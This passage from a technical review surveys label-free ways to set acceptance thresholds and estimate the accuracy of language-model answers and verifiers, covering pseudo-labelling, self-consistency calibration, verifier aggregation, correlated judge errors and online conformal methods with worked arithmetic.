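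FlexMatch lowers the threshold for the harder classes. At each step it counts the unlabelled images that the model has assigned to each class with confidence above 0.95. It divides each count by the largest one to get a ratio β, and sets the class's threshold to

$$0.95 \times \frac{\beta}{2-\beta}.$$

A class with half as many confident predictions as the leading class gets a threshold of about 0.32. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) points out that this rule assumes that classes are equally common and treats a low count as a sign of difficulty. The rule therefore also lowers the threshold for a class that is simply rare.

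Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, removed the fixed 0.95 as well. Their overall threshold starts at 1 divided by the number of classes and then follows the model's average confidence on unlabelled images:

$$\tau_t = \rho\,\tau_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\times(\text{average confidence in the current batch}).$$

The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the threshold moves. With ρ at 0.9, a threshold of 0.60 and a batch average of 0.80 give a new threshold of 0.62. FreeMatch then adjusts the threshold for each class $c$ using $\tilde p_t(c)$, a running average of the probability that the model gives to that class:

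$$\tau_t(c) = \frac{\tilde p_t(c)}{\max_{c'}\tilde p_t(c')}\,\tau_t.$$

The threshold starts low, so that the model can learn from more images, and rises as the model becomes more confident. With 40 labelled images from the STL-10 image dataset, the error rate was 36.0% for FixMatch, 29.2% for FlexMatch and 15.6% for FreeMatch. Each figure is the lowest error among all the versions saved during training, and identifying the best version requires labels.

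Wang and colleagues tried eight threshold rules on CIFAR-10, another image collection, again with 40 labels. The quantile rule, which accepted a preset share of predictions, did worst, with an error rate of 16.7%, compared with 7.5% for the fixed threshold and 4.9% for FreeMatch's. They suggest that the preset share failed because the right share changes as the model learns. They tested the rules on only one collection in this comparison, but their explanation agrees with the arithmetic above.

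Changing the threshold during training did not always help. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, FlexMatch had an error rate of 8.2% with 40 labels, compared with 3.8% for FixMatch, which uses a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues found that a low threshold early in training also hurt FreeMatch on SVHN, so they kept the threshold between 0.90 and 0.95, which made it almost fixed.

FreeMatch's two equations still appear in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), which studies data in which a few classes are much more common than the rest. With such data, the class adjustment can set very low thresholds for rare classes. If the running average is 0.40 for the most common of ten classes and 0.02 for a rare one, an overall threshold of 0.95 falls below 0.05 for the rare class. The model's top choice among ten classes always has a probability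 of at least 0.10, so every prediction of the rare class would pass. Wang and colleagues nonetheless report that FreeMatch improves results on unbalanced data.

All these methods keep training on their labelled images, which gives the model some outside correction. A deployed system such as CLOSE has no such correction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even FreeMatch's adjustments are based on the model's own predictions, so the threshold rises with confidence whether or not accuracy has improved.

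### A floor under a moving threshold

A threshold that follows recent scores will fall when they fall. *Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard against this in a system that automates scientific computing. The system uses language models in sequence. One picks a statistical method, others write the code, and another evaluates the results. At each handover, the system converts the two adjacent texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. If the similarity is below the threshold, the system tries again at some checkpoints and only issues a warning at others.

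For most checkpoints, the thresholds start at hand-chosen values of 0.25 to 0.35. They rise when successive texts match closely and fall when the problem is harder to match, though the paper gives no formula for the update. Each of these thresholds also has a floor between 0.15 and 0.25. The floor is meant to be based on the similarity of unrelated pairs of texts from the same field, which share only vocabulary, so that a handover passes only if its similarity would be unusual for such a pair. For example, if 95% of unrelated pairs score below 0.20, a floor of 0.20 lets through at most 5% of them. The researchers also treat a threshold that keeps falling as a warning sign.

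The floor needs no human marking because a random pairing is a mismatch by construction. It therefore gives a limit on the false-accept rate for one kind of error, which the spread of scores cannot. This limit would be very useful if every wrong output resembled an unrelated pair. For the earlier verifier that passed 700 of 1,000 answers, a false-accept rate of at most 30% meant that at most about 18% of accepted answers were wrong. A false-accept rate of 5% would lower that maximum to about 2.3%.

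Most real mistakes are closer to the right answer than random text is. Code that implements the wrong statistical method shares most of its vocabulary with a plan for the right one, and the 5% limit does not apply to it. In one test, however, Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues secretly swapped the method named in the plan, and the similarity check flagged the resulting code before it ran. They did not compare the system with and without the floor, so the floor's contribution is unknown.

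Another of their tests shows that two texts can match and both be wrong. A user asked for a sensitivity analysis and explicitly ruled out Sobol indices, a common method. In two of three runs without the checkpoints, the code used a different method from the one the system had selected. In all three runs with the checkpoints, the code matched the selection. But the system had selected Sobol indices each time, so all three runs passed the checkpoints while using the method the user had ruled out.

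## Can agreement take the place of labels?

A match between two answers is evidence that they are correct if wrong answers usually differ from one another, although both can be wrong. A system can compare several answers from one model or the verdicts of several verifiers. Neither comparison needs ground-truth labels, but both become misleading when the answers or verdicts share mistakes.

### Two answers from one model

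Measuring self-consistency usually takes many samples. If a model would repeat an answer 70% of the time, one extra sample shows only a match or a mismatch. Zollo and colleagues avoid the cost by pooling single comparisons across many questions. Their method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), has four steps:

1. The model answers each of a few hundred unlabelled questions twice, independently. The system records a 1 if the two final answers match and a 0 if they don't. Answers to maths problems must be identical. For other questions, a small language model checks whether each answer implies the other.
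2. The system scores the first answer. In the simplest version, the score is the average probability that the model gave to the words it wrote.
3. Isotonic regression turns scores into agreement rates. It fits the curve that best matches the 1s and 0s without ever falling as the score rises.
4. In use, the model answers each new question only once. The system finds the nearest score on the curve and reports its agreement rate as the confidence.

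Suppose five questions, in order of rising score, have the results 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third results are out of order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average. The fitted rates are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With hundreds of questions, each step of the curve averages many comparisons. A confidence of 0.9 then means the model repeats about nine in ten answers with similar scores.

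Other versions of BASC replace the word probabilities with a score trained to predict agreement. The score is trained on the model's internal state or, if that is hidden, on a second model's processing of the question and answer.

Zollo and colleagues tested BASC on 36 pairs of models and question sets, with 400 unlabelled questions for each pair. The averages were:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
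|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| BASC on word probabilities | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a trained score, two answers per training question | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| BASC with a trained score, five answers per training question | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| The same two-stage method with ground-truth labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement across 100 samples for every new question | 0.090 | 0.836 |

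The simplest version of BASC removed about two-thirds of the calibration error, which is most of the reduction achieved with ground-truth labels. Like temperature scaling, it did not improve the ranking, so an operator who wants fewer errors at the same coverage needs a trained score or more samples. Taking 100 samples for every new question gave by far the best ranking but took about 100 times as much computation.

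In the last row, with 100 samples, the reported confidence is very close to true self-consistency. Most of the remaining calibration error is therefore the proxy gap between self-consistency and correctness, which more sampling would not reduce. The remaining error averaged 0.037 on maths problems and 0.144 on the other questions, which were much harder for the models.

BASC's only guarantee is that its confidence approaches self-consistency as the number of unlabelled questions grows. Halving the bound takes more than 64 times as many questions, and Zollo and colleagues say it is not tight at the sizes they used. They also acknowledge that BASC will report high confidence in a wrong answer if the model keeps giving it.

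The guarantee no longer applies when new questions come from a different source. Zollo and colleagues tested this by fitting BASC on one group of languages or one question set and using it on another. The average calibration error across these tests was 0.175 for word probabilities, 0.134 for BASC on word probabilities and 0.110 for BASC with a trained score. In a test between two sets of maths problems, the simplest version of BASC had a higher error than the raw word probabilities (0.140 against 0.101). An operator could avoid some of this error by refitting the curve on unlabelled questions from the new source.

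### Working out accuracy from agreement

Three verifiers with independent errors are enough to estimate their accuracy from their verdicts alone. The calculation is simplest if each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers.

Let $Y$ be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let $V_i$ be +1 if verifier $i$ passes the answer and −1 if it fails it. The product $V_iY$ is +1 when the verifier is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average, $\theta_i$, is twice the verifier's accuracy minus 1, so a perfect verifier has $\theta_i = 1$ and a coin toss has $\theta_i = 0$. Since $Y^2 = 1$, the product of two verdicts is $V_iV_j = (V_iY)(V_jY)$. If the errors are independent, the average of this product is

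$$\mathbb{E}[V_iV_j] = \theta_i\,\theta_j.$$

The left side requires no labels. It is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, minus the share on which they differ. Three verifiers give three such products, which together determine all three accuracies. For the first verifier,

$$\theta_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[V_1V_2]\;\mathbb{E}[V_1V_3]}{\mathbb{E}[V_2V_3]}}.$$

Taking the positive square root assumes that the verifiers do better than chance, because three verifiers that were all worse than chance by the same amounts would give the same products.

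Suppose all three are 80% accurate, so each $\theta_i$ is 0.6. Any two are both right on 64% of answers and both wrong on 4%, so they match on 68% and differ on 32%. Each product is 0.36, and the formula correctly gives 0.6, or 80% accuracy.

Now suppose all three verifiers are wrong together on 10% of answers, and each is wrong alone on a separate 10%. Each verifier is still 80% accurate, but any two now match on 80% of answers, which raises the products to 0.6. The formula gives $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$, an estimated accuracy of about 89%.

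The estimated error among accepted answers is much further off. Suppose half of all answers are correct, the blind spot affects correct and wrong answers equally, and the system accepts an answer only if all three verifiers pass it. The estimated error is 0.2%, which is what three independent verifiers with 89% accuracy would produce, but the actual error is 14%.

Collecting more verdicts would not reveal the mistake, because three independent verifiers with 89% accuracy would produce the same mix of verdicts. The formula measures how well each verifier detects whatever makes the verdicts agree. If the verifiers all respond to how plausible an answer looks, and their errors about plausibility are independent, the formula gives their accuracy at judging plausibility.

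Statisticians developed this kind of estimate long before language models. Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated the error rates of human observers with an algorithm that estimates the true labels from the current error rates, recalculates the error rates from those labels, and repeats until the values settle. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two medical tests are enough to estimate error rates this way, without true labels, if doctors give both tests to two groups of patients with different rates of disease. This gives six measurements for six unknowns: two error rates for each test and one disease rate for each group.

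The Hui and Walter method requires each test to have the same error rates in both groups. For verifiers, the groups could be an easy and a hard batch of answers, but a verifier's error rates often change with difficulty.

### Weaver and its successors

Weaver, a method first released in June 2025, applies this idea to language-model judges and reward models (models trained to score responses by how much people would like them). In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) used 33 of these verifiers to choose the best of 100 answers to each question.

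Weaver first converts every score into a pass or a fail. It drops verifiers whose pass rates are implausible given the share of correct answers, such as one that passes nearly everything when about half the answers are correct. It then counts how often each pair of verifiers passes the same answer, fails the same answer or disagrees. If errors are independent, the share of answers that verifiers $i$ and $j$ both pass should be

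$$p\,(1-r_i)(1-r_j) + (1-p)\,a_i\,a_j,$$

where $p$ is again the share of correct answers and $a$ and $r$ are the false-accept and false-reject rates. Weaver searches for the error rates that bring this prediction, and similar ones for the other outcomes, as close as possible to the observed counts for all pairs at once. This procedure is a form of moment matching.

Finally, Weaver combines the verdicts on each answer using Bayes' rule. For the earlier verifier that passed 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a pass triples the odds of correctness and a fail divides them by seven. Weaver chooses the answer with the highest resulting probability.

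Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge. Its first answer was correct 68.4% of the time on average. Choosing the most common answer raised this to 72.2%, and using Weaver to choose raised it to 87.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%, because the remaining questions had no correct answer among the 100.

Weaver still needs a few labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used labels for about 1% of the questions, or five to ten per benchmark, to estimate the share of correct answers and set the pass marks. They also used labelled training questions to exclude reward models that did no better than chance. In one comparison, using a fixed pass mark of 0.5 instead of labelled questions gave an average of 79.0%. Labelling 1% of questions raised it to 84.5% and labelling 5% raised it to 87.5%, but labelling more made no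 further difference.

These results concern choosing among 100 answers, which depends only on the order of the probabilities, while an acceptance threshold depends on their values. In the blind-spot example, the method would still rank an answer with three passes above one with two, even though its error estimate was far too low. Weaver's success at choosing answers therefore doesn't show that 95% of the answers to which it assigns a 95% probability are correct.

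*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the remaining labels. It first tested an existing label-free method that assumes verifiers make independent errors. That method did worse than a plain average of the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings, which is good evidence that real verifiers' errors are not independent.

FUSE tests without labels whether verifiers' errors are dependent. For any three verifiers, it divides the three-way covariance of their verdicts by the covariance of the first two. If errors are independent, this ratio depends only on the third verifier. With four or more verifiers, FUSE can hold the third fixed, vary the other two and check whether the ratio changes.

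FUSE chooses a pass mark for each verifier that makes these ratios as equal as possible, then estimates the error rates. It uses them to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct, and fits the final weights using these probabilities as pseudo-labels. Although it used no labels, FUSE typically matched or beat methods that used some, including Weaver. On a set of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, however, it had no clear advantage over a plain average.

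Unequal ratios prove that the errors are dependent, but dependent errors can also produce equal ratios. This happens when every verifier responds to plausibility, as in the earlier example, and the estimates are still wrong. FUSE also chooses its pass marks to make the verdicts look independent, not to keep the error among accepted answers below a target.

Researchers have also begun to use Weaver outside question answering. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) adapts it to check generated layouts and lets a verifier abstain instead of passing or failing every layout.

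### Votes as a threshold

A simpler approach skips the estimation and accepts an answer if enough systems agree on it. *VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with four programs that convert drawings of molecules in scientific papers into chemical structures. It translates the structures into standard identifiers, so that two ways of writing the same molecule match, and then counts the votes for the most common identifier.

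They tested VERDICT on 263 drawings from chemistry journals whose correct structures they knew:

| Votes required | Coverage | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 100% | 25.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 81.7% | 11.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 52.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 of 4 | 22.4% | 1.7% |

Requiring three votes instead of two removed 22 of the 24 errors among the accepted drawings. Requiring all four votes cut coverage by more than half and did not lower the error rate.

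The number of votes had an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.666 for one program's own confidence. Another check, which redrew the predicted molecule and compared it with the original picture, had an AUROC of only 0.547 because it mostly picked up differences in drawing style.

VERDICT also includes a direct comparison with self-agreement. Guan and colleagues gave three of the programs a clean drawing of the molecule each had just predicted, to see whether it would read the same molecule again. DECIMER did so 92.2% of the time, but its self-agreement only weakly predicted whether its original reading was correct (AUROC 0.566), perhaps because a very consistent program repeats its mistakes. MolNexTR read the same molecule again only 70.1% of the time, yet its self-agreement was a much better predictor (0.808).

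Agreement probably works well here partly because there are so many possible molecules. Two programs that misread the same drawing seldom produce the same wrong molecule unless something pushes both towards it, whereas two wrong pass-or-fail verdicts on the same answer always match. Programs do sometimes misread a drawing in the same way. When Guan and colleagues loosened the matching rule, they gained 2,193 agreements on unlabelled drawings, all of them on fragments or structures with placeholders instead of complete molecules.

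The two thresholds depend partly on labels, because Guan and colleagues chose them on the same labelled drawings they used to report the results. Allowing for this, they put upper bounds on the error of 17.1% for two votes and 6.0% for three. The three-vote rule had error rates between 0.8% and 4.2% on patent figures, hand-drawn structures and a third collection. They then ran VERDICT on drawings from open-access papers, and a chemist checked 400 of the accepted structures. Excluding those the chemist could not score, 1 of the 199 structures with at least three votes was wrong, as were 8 of the 191 with two.

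Requiring three votes is a weaker test on a panel of five than on a panel of four. When Guan and colleagues added a fifth program, the three-vote rule accepted 67.3% of the journal drawings instead of 52.5%, and the error rose from 2.2% to 4.5%. The rise in error was not statistically significant.

### When the whole panel is wrong

Many systems send an answer for further checking only when their verifiers disagree, so they never check an answer that all the verifiers wrongly accept. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often this happens with three small language models that judged factual claims without looking anything up. Some claims were genuine, and others had a number or a name changed.

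They first excluded altered claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could not recognise as false. Of the remaining claims with a changed number, all three judges accepted 15.9%, about 3 times the rate that independent errors would produce. For claims with a changed name, the figure was 3.1%, about 18 times the rate that independent errors would produce.

Zhou and Lin then compared several acceptance rules on all the claims, including those that GPT-4o had missed. For claims with changed numbers, the results were:

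| Rule | Altered claims accepted | Genuine claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if most judges accept | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Accept only if all judges accept | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| Show the judges a trusted source if they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Show the judges a trusted source before any majority acceptance | 0% | 58.1% |

Requiring all three judges to agree halved the false-accept rate, but it also halved the share of genuine claims accepted. The test used equal numbers of genuine and altered claims, so about 42% of accepted claims were false under either of the first two rules. A stricter vote helped with changed names, reducing the share of accepted claims that were false from about 16% to 8%.

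Checking only the disagreements against a source recovered many genuine claims but did not remove any unanimous false acceptances. Checking all majority acceptances removed every false acceptance. This was a best case, because each source was reliable and directly contradicted the altered claim. In a separate test on scientific claims, which used sources from a weak search tool, the false-accept rate fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of genuine claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%.

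Using larger judges did not prevent unanimous errors. Of 190 scientific claims that published evidence contradicted, the three small models unanimously accepted 10. A panel of three larger models, two of them with at least 70 billion parameters, unanimously accepted 21.

JuryProbe tests whether a panel needs these extra checks. It gives the judges claims known to be false and measures how often they wrongly accept the same ones. If the overlap is large, the system checks every claim the panel accepts. The test needs labels, although a program can create some of them by altering claims known to be true. It also needs to be repeated for different kinds of false claims, because a panel that passes on one kind may fail on another.

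A panel can also agree too readily that something is false. In a test for the *HALLMARK* benchmark, three language models checked citations, including 52 to real papers that the benchmark had originally mislabelled as invented. The majority vote, with "uncertain" counted as invented, repeated the mistake for 35 of the 52, though it correctly identified 97.5% of the invented citations. Using the three models to correct the benchmark's labels would therefore have left most of the original mistakes in place.

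### How many independent votes does a panel have?

The effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel provides. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}.$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if they always make the same mistakes.

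In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

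The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and an operator who accepted only these unanimous verdicts would have had an error rate of 9.1%, compared with an expected 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

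Some of these items were ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes. Changing the prompt made little difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number slightly, to 1.9.

Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between them. It averaged about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). The Dawid and Skene algorithm was 70.7% accurate on this task, slightly below a simple majority vote, although it beat the majority vote by 0.8 points on another of Kohli's datasets.

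Newer models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to make the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

A panel with a higher effective number of votes isn't always more accurate. In the same study, a mixed panel of six leading models and five smaller ones had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. The weaker judges made different mistakes, but also more of them. The effective number measures only how much errors overlap, so an operator also needs to know the judges' error rates.

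Calculating the effective number of votes requires labels, since it depends on which verdicts are wrong. Correlation between votes is a poor substitute. In another experiment, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reversed the correct labels on some items where judges with a known bias already favoured the wrong response. When a fifth of the labels were reversed, the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel appeared more independent, with 6.0 effective votes instead of 3.4. But on items where at least three-quarters of the judges agreed, 21% of the verdicts were wrong.

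## How is a threshold adjusted from a verifier's pass and fail verdicts?

Some verifiers, such as a test suite that takes an hour, are fairly reliable but too slow to run on every answer. A system can score every answer with a faster method, run the slow verifier on some of them, and use its pass and fail verdicts to adjust the threshold as it goes. The procedure needs no ground-truth labels if the slow verifier needs none.

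### Two thresholds with a costly check between them

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this idea called Selective Strong Verification. The system gives each answer an easily obtained score between 0 and 1. It accepts answers that score above an upper threshold and rejects those below a lower one. It runs a strong check on answers between the two thresholds and follows the verdict. It also runs the strong check on a small random share of the other answers.

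Calibrated scores make it easiest to see why a system would use two thresholds. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as running ten checks, and rejecting a correct one is as bad as running five. If an answer has a 95% chance of being correct, accepting it has an expected loss of half a check, so the system should accept it without checking. At 60%, the expected loss is four checks for accepting and three for rejecting, so the system should run one check instead. Under these assumptions, it should accept answers that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.2 and check those in between.

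Real scores are rarely calibrated, so the operator can't calculate the thresholds this way. Instead, the operator sets a target α for the false-accept rate and a target β for the false-reject rate, and the system adjusts the thresholds to move the two rates towards these targets.

### How the thresholds move

Whenever the costly check fails an answer with score $w$, the system updates the upper threshold:

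$$\tau_A \leftarrow \tau_A + \eta\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[w>\tau_A]-\alpha}{c}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[w>\tau_A]$ is 1 if the answer scored above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The step size η controls how fast the threshold moves, and $c$ is the probability that the system checks an answer in a given part of the score range. In the middle band, $c$ is 1.

Suppose the target is 0.1, the step size is 0.01 and the system checks a tenth of the answers above the upper threshold. If it finds a wrong answer there, the threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.09. A wrong answer in the middle band lowers the threshold by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and correct answers don't change it.

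Dividing by $c$ makes each wrong answer that the system finds also count for the ones it didn't check. Only one in ten of the wrong answers above the threshold is checked, so on average each of them raises the threshold by 0.009, nine times as much as a wrong answer in the band lowers it. The rises and falls therefore cancel when one wrong answer in ten scores above the threshold, which is the target.

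Without the division, each wrong answer found above the threshold would raise the threshold by only 0.009. The average would be 0.0009 across all wrong answers above the threshold, whether found or not. If all the other wrong answers were in the band, the threshold would settle with about 53% of wrong answers scoring above it.

The random checks of accepted answers matter just as much. Without them, the system would find wrong answers only in or below the band, and each of those lowers the threshold. The threshold would keep falling and the system would accept more and more answers, with no verdicts to show that the threshold was too low.

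The lower threshold works the same way in reverse. It moves only when the check passes an answer. It falls if the answer scored below the threshold and rises slightly otherwise. A final rule stops the two thresholds from crossing.

### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the false-accept rate stays below α plus a margin. The proof makes no assumptions about the questions, the model or the cheap score, so it allows for questions that get harder over time. For a stream whose length is fixed in advance and which contains $N$ wrong answers, the margin is

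$$\frac{1+2\eta/c}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{cN}}+\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3cN},$$

where $c$ is now the smallest checking probability and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A matching bound holds for the false-reject rate.

The margin is very wide on short streams. With the settings above and δ at 5%, the proof limits the false-accept rate to about 53% after 1,000 wrong answers, 21% after 10,000 and 13% after 100,000. Checking more answers narrows the margin but takes more work. The bound applies to the running total, so errors can still cluster.

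Even when both targets are met, the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the base rate of correct answers. If both rates are exactly 10%, 4.5% of accepted answers are wrong when 70% of all answers are correct, and 20.6% are wrong when only 30% of all answers are correct.

The update is a form of online conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust a threshold after each observed mistake. Several of these methods handle missing feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers the case where the system sees the true label with a fixed probability, and *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) covers language models that may decline to answer.

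### Tests on maths problems and Sudoku

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on competition maths problems and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and a second language model, DeepSeek-Chat, gave the quick scores. In the maths test, the system kept requesting answers until it accepted one or ran out of attempts, and this retrying can itself let more errors through.

The costly checks in both tests used the correct answers. GPT-4o compared each maths answer with an answer key, and a program compared each Sudoku move with the puzzle's only solution. These tests therefore show how well the thresholds adjust to ground-truth labels that the system receives only some of the time.

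The error rates settled close to their targets. With both targets at 5%, the final rates on the maths problems were between 4.3% and 5.3%. The Sudoku results show how much checking the method saved:

| Both targets | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
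| Never check | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, the system solved almost as many puzzles as when it checked every move, using 46% fewer checks. The saving was smaller on the hardest maths problems, where the system solved 60% using 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% using 2.8 checks when it checked everything. The low-compute score's AUROC was 0.88 on the easiest group of problems and 0.74 on the hardest, so more of the hard answers fell in the middle band.

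### Choosing among several cheap verifiers

A cheap verifier may work well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to a pool of cheap verifiers with different costs. Each has its own two thresholds, and the system picks one verifier at random for each answer, favouring those that have done well.

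The system judges a verifier by a loss that combines accuracy and cost:

$$\text{loss} = \lambda\,(s-g)^2 + (1-\lambda)\times\text{cost}.$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score, $g$ is the costly check's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and λ sets the balance between squared error and cost. The costs are known in advance, but the system can compute a verifier's squared error only when it has both picked that verifier and run the costly check. It therefore divides the squared error by the probability of both events. If it picks a verifier 20% of the time and checks 10% of the answers that verifier accepts, it multiplies each squared error from those checks by 50. Verifiers with higher losses lose weight exponentially, and over a long stream the average loss approaches that of the best single verifier.

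Hajihashemi and Shen also improve the scores by using logistic regression to combine each verifier's score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree. The system refits the regression as costly verdicts arrive.

They tested a pool of two small models on maths, logic puzzles, algebra and trivia, with both targets at 20%. The pooled method met both targets on all four question sets, with false-accept rates between 14% and 20%. It solved 73.3% of the maths problems, compared with 69.8% for the better single verifier, and its total checking cost was about 10% lower. It also learned to use the cheaper verifier less often on hard problems (19% of the time) than on easy ones (55%).

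The single verifiers, which used the original method, had false-accept rates between 26% and 84%. These results are consistent with the earlier proof because the streams were short, with at most 600 questions per set and five candidate answers per question. The proof would limit the false-accept rate only to about 89% for a 20% target and 500 wrong answers, given the step size and checking rate from the worked example.

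Part of the improvement probably came from the better scores. On the maths problems, the small models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so a threshold on those scores alone could do little to filter them out. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the gains to the scores, the choice of verifier and the selective checks together.

### Betting on whether a threshold is safe

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) limit the share of accepted answers that fail the verifier. They give the example of a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of a model's released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and cited guidelines. The hospital needs the limit to hold throughout, because a low average over the year wouldn't undo a cluster of failures in the first month.

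Their method tests 15 candidate thresholds at once. For each one, imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and bets that fewer than the permitted share of answers accepted at that threshold will fail. The bettor can't borrow, and chooses each stake before seeing the verdict. If $\alpha$ is now the permitted share of failures, each verdict on an answer that the threshold would accept changes the bettor's wealth as follows:

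$$\text{pass: multiply by } 1+\lambda\alpha, \qquad \text{fail: multiply by } 1-\lambda(1-\alpha).$$

λ is the size of the stake. With a limit of 20% and a stake of 0.5, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a fail multiplies it by 0.6. If exactly 20% of answers fail, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, so the bet is fair. If more than 20% fail, the bettor loses on average.

Statisticians call a running total like this an e-process. By Ville's inequality, if every bet is fair or worse, the chance that $1 ever grows to $150 is at most 1 in 150, however long the betting continues. Reaching $150 is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe. Because the limit covers the whole sequence of bets, the system can check the total after every verdict, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test would raise the chance of a false alarm.

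The $150 figure comes from dividing a 10% chance of error equally among 15 thresholds, which gives each a 1 in 150 chance. The system certifies a threshold when that threshold's bettor reaches $150, and it uses the most permissive certified threshold. It accepts nothing until it has certified one.

In the example with a 20% limit and a stake of 0.5, a threshold at which 10% of answers fail would typically take about 145 verdicts to certify. Khosravi and Huo instead vary the stake, increasing it when the past failure rate is well below the limit and setting it to zero when the rate is at or above the limit. For a given coverage, halving the gap between the failure rate and the limit makes certification take about four times as long. They prove that no other method could do much better, so the main way to speed up certification is to use a score that separates passes from failures more clearly.

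### What the bets assume

The system must fix the model, the score and the threshold for an answer before it receives the verdict. It can still retrain the model between answers, which many older methods don't allow.

Stricter thresholds must also have failure rates no higher than looser ones. Otherwise, certifying a loose threshold would not show that the stricter ones were safe. Khosravi and Huo encourage this ordering with a calibration step before the system is deployed. The model answers each question in a held-out set five times, and the raw score is the share of answers that match the most common one. Isotonic regression, which BASC also uses, then fits a curve to the verdicts on these answers. This orders the failure rates correctly on the held-out questions, but new questions or a retrained model could break that order.

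Finally, a threshold must stay safe after the system certifies it, because the version used in the main tests never withdraws a certificate. In the tax example, a threshold certified in December would stay in use after the law changed in January, even if the verifier knew the new law and began failing a third of the accepted answers. Selective Strong Verification would raise its threshold in that situation.

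Khosravi and Huo also describe a version that clears all certificates at set times and starts the bets again. After each restart, the system accepts nothing until it has certified a threshold again, which takes roughly 100 to 400 answers. In one of their tests, with eight rounds of retraining, the most permissive safe threshold became stricter three times, so the assumption that safe thresholds stay safe held only approximately.

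If the theorem's assumptions hold, the settings used in the tests give at least an 80% chance that the failure rate among accepted answers always stays below the limit plus a margin. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of accepted answers. The theorem doesn't specify the constants in the margin, so the hospital can't use it to show that the failure rate will stay below 5%.

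### How often the limit held

Khosravi and Huo tested eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance, science and maths. They kept a fifth of each set for calibration, and the verifier compared each answer with the known correct one. These tests therefore used ground-truth labels in both the calibration and the betting. Four of the results were:

| Questions | Failures with no threshold | Limit | Coverage | Failures among accepted |
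|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 10.0% | 10% | 56.2% | 7.8% |
| Legal cases (CaseHOLD) | 34.0% | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% |

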